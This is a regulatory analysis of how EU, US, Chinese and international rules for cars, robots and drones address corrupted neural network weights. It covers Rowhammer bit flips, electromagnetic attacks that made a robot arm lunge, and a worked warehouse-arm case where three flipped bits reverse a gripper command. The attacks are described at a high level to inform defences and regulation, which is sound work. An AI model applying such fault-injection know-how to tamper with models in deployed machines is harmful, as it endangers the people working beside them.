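Dividing the work by cause makes sense for analysing risks, but it can mean that neither team examines deliberate bit flips. The safety team may show that random flips are rare enough, while the security team focuses on communication networks, keys and updates and assumes that the safety team has dealt with memory errors. ISO 26262 does require the two teams to communicate. A simple remedy is to make one team responsible for the weights in memory and have it consider both accidental and deliberate flips.

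### The European Union

EU law makes Regulation 155 compulsory for new vehicles. The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. These rules require the maker to run a safety management system and to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, according to EUR-Lex. The lifetime requirement matters for fault attacks because they happen after approval.

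The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products. But it lists vehicles in a separate group, in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts that group from nearly all of the Act's direct obligations. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new type-approval rules.

Article 15 contains the requirements most relevant to a corrupted model. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their makers must address attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models and deceptive inputs. The article doesn't include hardware fault attacks among its examples. If the Commission copied Article 15 into vehicle law word for word, a corrupted weight would fall under the general duty of resilience, much as it falls under "any other relevant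 risk" today.

### The United States

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval. NHTSA can act later if it finds a problem. By law, each standard must be objective, so that a maker can test whether a vehicle complies.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the global technical regulation but argued that safety management systems and safety cases fit badly with this approach. It wrote that they regulate how a company works and don't establish a minimum level of safety performance. The objection is partly right, because two carmakers could follow the same process for assessing bit flips in a network's weights, reach different conclusions about whether an attack is feasible, and sell cars with very different protection. But a purely performance-based standard needs a test, and no test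 can cover billions of possible pairs of bit flips.

Federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and NHTSA is updating it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a year-long call for comments on 31 July 2026, with 15 possible chapters for the updated guidance. They include safety management, safety cases and data monitoring, but none is specifically about cybersecurity or hardware faults. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes how the agency has also spent much of 2026 looking for rules to relax.

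NHTSA's strongest tool is the recall. A maker must report a safety-related defect within five working days of deciding that it exists, and must then repair the vehicles free of charge. If the maker doesn't act, the agency can investigate and order a recall. The law's definition of a defect includes defects in performance and components, which is broad enough to cover a memory chip that lets an attacker corrupt the steering. The agency would still have to show that the risk was unreasonable.

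A recall doesn't require a crash. In July 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the vulnerability. The company said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, so the case shows the effect of public pressure more clearly than it shows what the law requires. The researchers had also stopped a moving car from miles away, which is a stronger reason for a recall than flipping a bit in a neural network's weights in a laboratory would be.

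US recall law also covers vehicle equipment, so it can apply to companies that don't make cars. In October 2016 NHTSA demanded safety information from comma.ai about a driver-assistance device the company planned to sell. Comma.ai cancelled the product and soon published openpilot as open-source software.

### China

China doesn't apply the UN regulations, but its mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, resembles Regulation 155. Both require a management system and a risk assessment. The Chinese standard has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will extend to existing types in 2028.

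The Chinese standard adds more specific technical requirements and test methods. It requires vehicles to protect critical stored data, such as braking parameters, from unauthorized changes. This could cover a flipped weight, which is an unauthorized change to data that can affect braking, though the requirement is as unclear about learned weights as entry 25.1 of the UN annex. The most natural laboratory test would be to try to overwrite the data through ordinary software, but a car could pass that test and still be vulnerable to Rowhammer.

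China also has a new standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was published on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over. China's representative at the UN said the standard is based on the draft global technical regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

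If the person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over after a fault, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition and be capable of changing lanes to do so. Changing lanes before stopping is better than stopping in the middle lane of a ring road, as some of Baidu's robotaxis did in Wuhan. But a car may not be able to do this if its only driving network is corrupted.

### Would a more specific rule help?

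Regulators are discussing whether general duties are enough for AI. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed requiring carmakers to have an AI management system, alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use. It would regulate carmakers' processes without adding AI-specific product tests. Carmakers would have to manage their models over the whole life of the car, but the proposal, as summarized, doesn't specifically address the model's weights in memory.

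Japan has asked for a review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Its concerns include the difficulty of explaining such a model's decisions, reproducing its behaviour, and finding the root cause of an accident. A flipped bit in the model's weights would make all three harder. An investigator who reran the recorded camera images through the original model would get a different output from the car's, and might blame the recording.

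A rule on corrupted weights could set a time limit instead of prescribing a technology. For example, a car might have to detect a changed weight within one second and start moving to a minimal risk condition. A test laboratory could flip a few bits in software while the car drove on a track, then measure the response. The laboratory wouldn't have to find the most harmful bits, because a hash check detects harmless and dangerous flips equally well. Such a rule would also fit the US preference for measurable standards.

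Such a rule wouldn't cover faults in calculations or program code. A strict limit might also lead manufacturers to build cars that stop for every harmless bit flip, so the test would need to count unnecessary stops as well as missed errors.

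## What do the rules for robots and drones require?

From 20 January 2027, makers of robots sold in the EU will have to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". That wording covers bit flips caused by cosmic rays and by attackers more clearly than any of the vehicle rules does. It is less clear whether a neural network's weights count as safety-critical data, and that depends mostly on what else stops the robot from hurting people.

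The wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which is one of several rules for robots and drones.

| Rule | Subject | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Machine safety in the EU | Until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Replaces the directive | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected products in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
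| AI Act, for machinery | High-risk AI in the EU | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation, due by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Published in 2025, voluntary |
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | Drone flights | Since 31 December 2020 |
| Part 107 | Small drones in the United States | Since 2016 |

Industry groups asked the EU to postpone the cybersecurity requirements from January to 11 December 2027 because the necessary standards would arrive too late, according to CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026). The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April the Commission expected no delay, and an amendment in July did not change the date.

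### Protection against corruption

The Machinery Regulation covers industrial arms, mobile robots and humanoids. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft, most household appliances, and machines built for the military or police.

Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires the maker to identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. If the robot's safety depends on the neural network moving it correctly, the network's weights are critical. If a separate controller keeps the robot too slow and weak to hurt anyone, the maker can argue that only that controller's software is critical.

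Section 1.2.1, on control systems, is harder to avoid. It requires that a hardware fault must not lead to a hazardous situation, and that the machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way if that could be dangerous. A neural network's weights are also called parameters, although the drafters were probably thinking of settings such as a speed limit. Both requirements were already in the 2006 directive, so they apply to robots on sale today.

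The new regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties. Horvath and colleagues have made a real robot arm lunge at a person by aiming electromagnetic pulses at the computer that ran its VLA model, so a maker would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. The maker could still argue that anyone close enough to do this has simpler ways to hurt the operator. For all of these duties, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker only has to come as close to it as possible.

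A European standard, EN 50742, will give makers a recognized way to meet section 1.1.9. It was in its final vote in early October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Under the standard, the maker lists the critical parts of the machine, estimates how capable an attacker is and how much opportunity they have, and gives each safety function a security level from 0 to 3. The protections include signed boot, strong authentication, and checksums or signatures that reveal altered messages.

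None of these would detect a bit flip in the weights in memory after the robot has started. But DIN's *Safety of Machinery* says the standard covers any data that could influence safety, so a regular hash check of the weights would fit within its scope. The project description in CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) excludes the safety of control systems, so makers need other standards for the rule on hardware faults.

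### Safety functions that learn

An ordinary robot arm isn't on the regulation's list of high-risk machines, so its maker can declare compliance without outside help. Machines in Part A of the list always need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Part A includes two new machine-learning categories. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes these as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

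A machine that uses machine learning for safety functions needs this assessment only if the behaviour is also self-evolving, a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but a network that its maker trained once and then froze may not qualify unless behaviour that comes from training counts as self-evolving. Gowling WLG interprets the requirement more broadly, concluding that any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions needs the assessment.

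On either reading, the system must ensure a safety function. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a European Trade Union Confederation article in Social Europe, gives the example of a forklift whose AI detects people and applies the emergency brake. A VLA model that only moves boxes has no safety function, even if its mistakes are just as dangerous.

Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct them. Their safety software must also record data on its decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. These rules would also help against corrupted weights. But the risk assessment for such machines covers hazards from their "intended evolution", which would not include a bit flip.

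### When is a robot's AI high-risk?

The AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk if the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Act's requirements were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in robots in August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into the group that the Act governs mainly through other laws, which already included road vehicles. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, according to the legal text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

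The amendment also excluded AI used solely for automation, convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA model that moves an arm beside people seems to fall under that exception. But an ordinary arm needs no third-party assessment, so the model probably isn't high-risk even if a wrong output could injure someone.

For high-risk AI, the new requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article requires a system to be resilient both to faults in general and to attempts by unauthorized people to alter its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Such attempts include flipping bits in the weights.

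The trade unions overstate the effect of the change when they object that it leaves machinery without AI-specific rules until 2028. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules for self-evolving systems, and the same amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in other products to August 2028. The unions have better grounds to worry that the Commission will copy the requirements incompletely, because the list of articles the Commission must reflect leaves out Article 25. That article requires a model's supplier to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information the maker needs to comply.

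### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software, including components sold separately, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*. A robot and the graphics card inside it can therefore both fall under the Act.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to protect stored and processed data against unauthorized changes and to report corruption, where their risk assessment shows that this is relevant. Of all the rules for robots, this one comes closest to covering an attacker who flips bits of a weight in memory. It doesn't depend on whether anyone could be injured. It probably doesn't cover errors caused by cosmic rays, because the Act is about cybersecurity.

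Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. A maker could breach this rule by selling a robot that runs software from many sources and uses a graphics card with error correction turned off, if researchers have already demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on that model of card.

The reporting duties already apply. Makers must send an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). A laboratory demonstration wouldn't trigger these duties, and attacks that nobody notices will go unreported. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

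### ISO 10218 and newer kinds of robot

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part is for robot makers and the other is for integrators, who build a robot into a complete application. The 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The term "collaborative" now describes only an application, no longer a robot itself, since even a slow, weak arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

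The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity for the first time, as far as it affects safety. The maker has to assess the threats and deal with any that could make the robot dangerous, such as unauthorized changes to its safety settings.

Like the failure-rate targets for cars, the standard's reliability requirements cover only random failures. A robot's safety functions, such as the emergency stop, commonly have to meet performance level d, which allows fewer than 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours. The requirement applies only to safety functions, so a VLA model that just decides where the arm should go normally needs no reliability rating.

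Driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots, have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. Humanoids are harder to fit into existing standards because they fall over when their motors lose power. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The balance controller in these robots is a safety function, so it needs as much protection from faults as the emergency stop.

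### Drones

EU drone rules depend mainly on how risky the flight is. In the open category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres. Riskier flights, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, usually require an authorization based on a risk assessment. The assessment considers whether the drone could leave its planned area, so a corrupted navigation network matters if it could steer the drone outside that area. A July 2026 regulation listed by EASA (2026) updated the rules on which drone and information-security incidents operators must report.

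The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products certified under EU aviation law. Most small drones have no such certificate, so their makers will have to protect stored data as robot makers do.

In the United States, Part 107 requires the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight and check its condition before flight. It sets no requirements for memory or neural networks. For some flights over people, a falling drone must not cause more injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 foot-pounds (15 or 34 joules) of energy. This limit applies whatever made the drone fall. A one-kilogram drone that falls from 50 metres has up to 490 joules, so it might need a parachute.

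### A warehouse arm with a corrupted model

Suppose a company sells a complete picking station in the EU in February 2027. An arm controlled by a VLA model lifts five-kilogram boxes from a shelf onto a belt, next to a worker who packs them. A separate, certified controller limits the arm's force and caps its speed at 0.25 metres per second. A malicious software package then flips three bits in the model's weights in memory. This reverses the gripper command, as three flips did in Gao and colleagues' test on recorded scenes.

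The robot maker has most of the duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, it has to assess the risk and make sure a hardware fault doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. If it had sold only the arm, the integrator who built the station would have most of these duties. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties also apply to the maker, but the Act's duty to protect data doesn't cover a station sold before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies it later.

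The model supplier has the fewest duties. The Machinery Regulation applies to companies that sell safety components, including software, but the supplier didn't design this model to perform a safety function. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold separately and defines software as computer code. A model sold with the program that runs it would qualify, but it is uncertain whether a file of weights alone would. The supplier can't prevent bit flips on another company's board, but it could provide a hash of the correct weights and say which bit flips do the most damage. The robot maker would have to ask for this in its contract.

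Under EU work-safety law, the site operator, as the employer, must provide suitable equipment, maintain it and protect its workers. The operator can also become a machine's manufacturer by substantially modifying it, as Cyprus's labour inspectorate has reminded companies, according to Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. (The notice gives the regulation's start date as 14 January, but an official correction changed it to 20 January.) Retraining the model on the warehouse's own boxes could count as a substantial modification, but only if the original maker hadn't planned for it and the added risk called for new protective measures.

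### Would a certified speed or force limit be enough?

A certified limit would be enough to prevent most injuries caused by the arm itself. The motor in an earlier example could press with 300 newtons close to the joint, while ISO's guidance for shared workspaces suggests a maximum of 140 newtons for a trapped hand. If the separate controller keeps the force below 140 newtons, it protects the hand even if every weight in the model is wrong.

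The limit wouldn't stop the arm from dropping a box, because opening a gripper takes neither speed nor much force. A five-kilogram box that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 74 joules of energy, while a three-kilogram arm moving at the speed limit has less than 0.1 joules. Section 1.2.1 also requires that nothing the machine holds fall or be ejected, so the station needs another safeguard that doesn't rely on the model, such as a controller that lets the gripper open only above the belt, or a barrier that keeps people's feet away.

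The limit also helps a maker argue that the weights aren't critical data and that the model isn't a safety component, because a failure of the model would no longer endanger anyone. Those arguments hold only if the safeguards cover every hazard, and a maker could easily overlook one like the falling box. The controller that enforces the limit also becomes critical, so the maker has to protect its software and settings from corruption. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to protect data regardless of the robot's limits.

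### Where the texts are silent

None of these rules or standards explicitly classifies a model's weights as software, data or parameters. None sets a time limit for a robot to detect a changed weight, or requires the maker to test how the model behaves after a bit flip.

The Machinery Regulation's record-keeping rules have a similar gap. A robot must be able to identify its installed safety software, and a log of uploaded versions must cover five years. After a bit flip in memory, both would still show the correct version. The duty to collect evidence of interventions may not help either, because a Rowhammer program never writes to the weights directly, so an ordinary log would not record the change.

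The Commission has to add AI requirements by August 2028. It could close part of this gap by stating in them that makers' duty to protect data covers a model's weights, both in storage and in memory while the robot is running.
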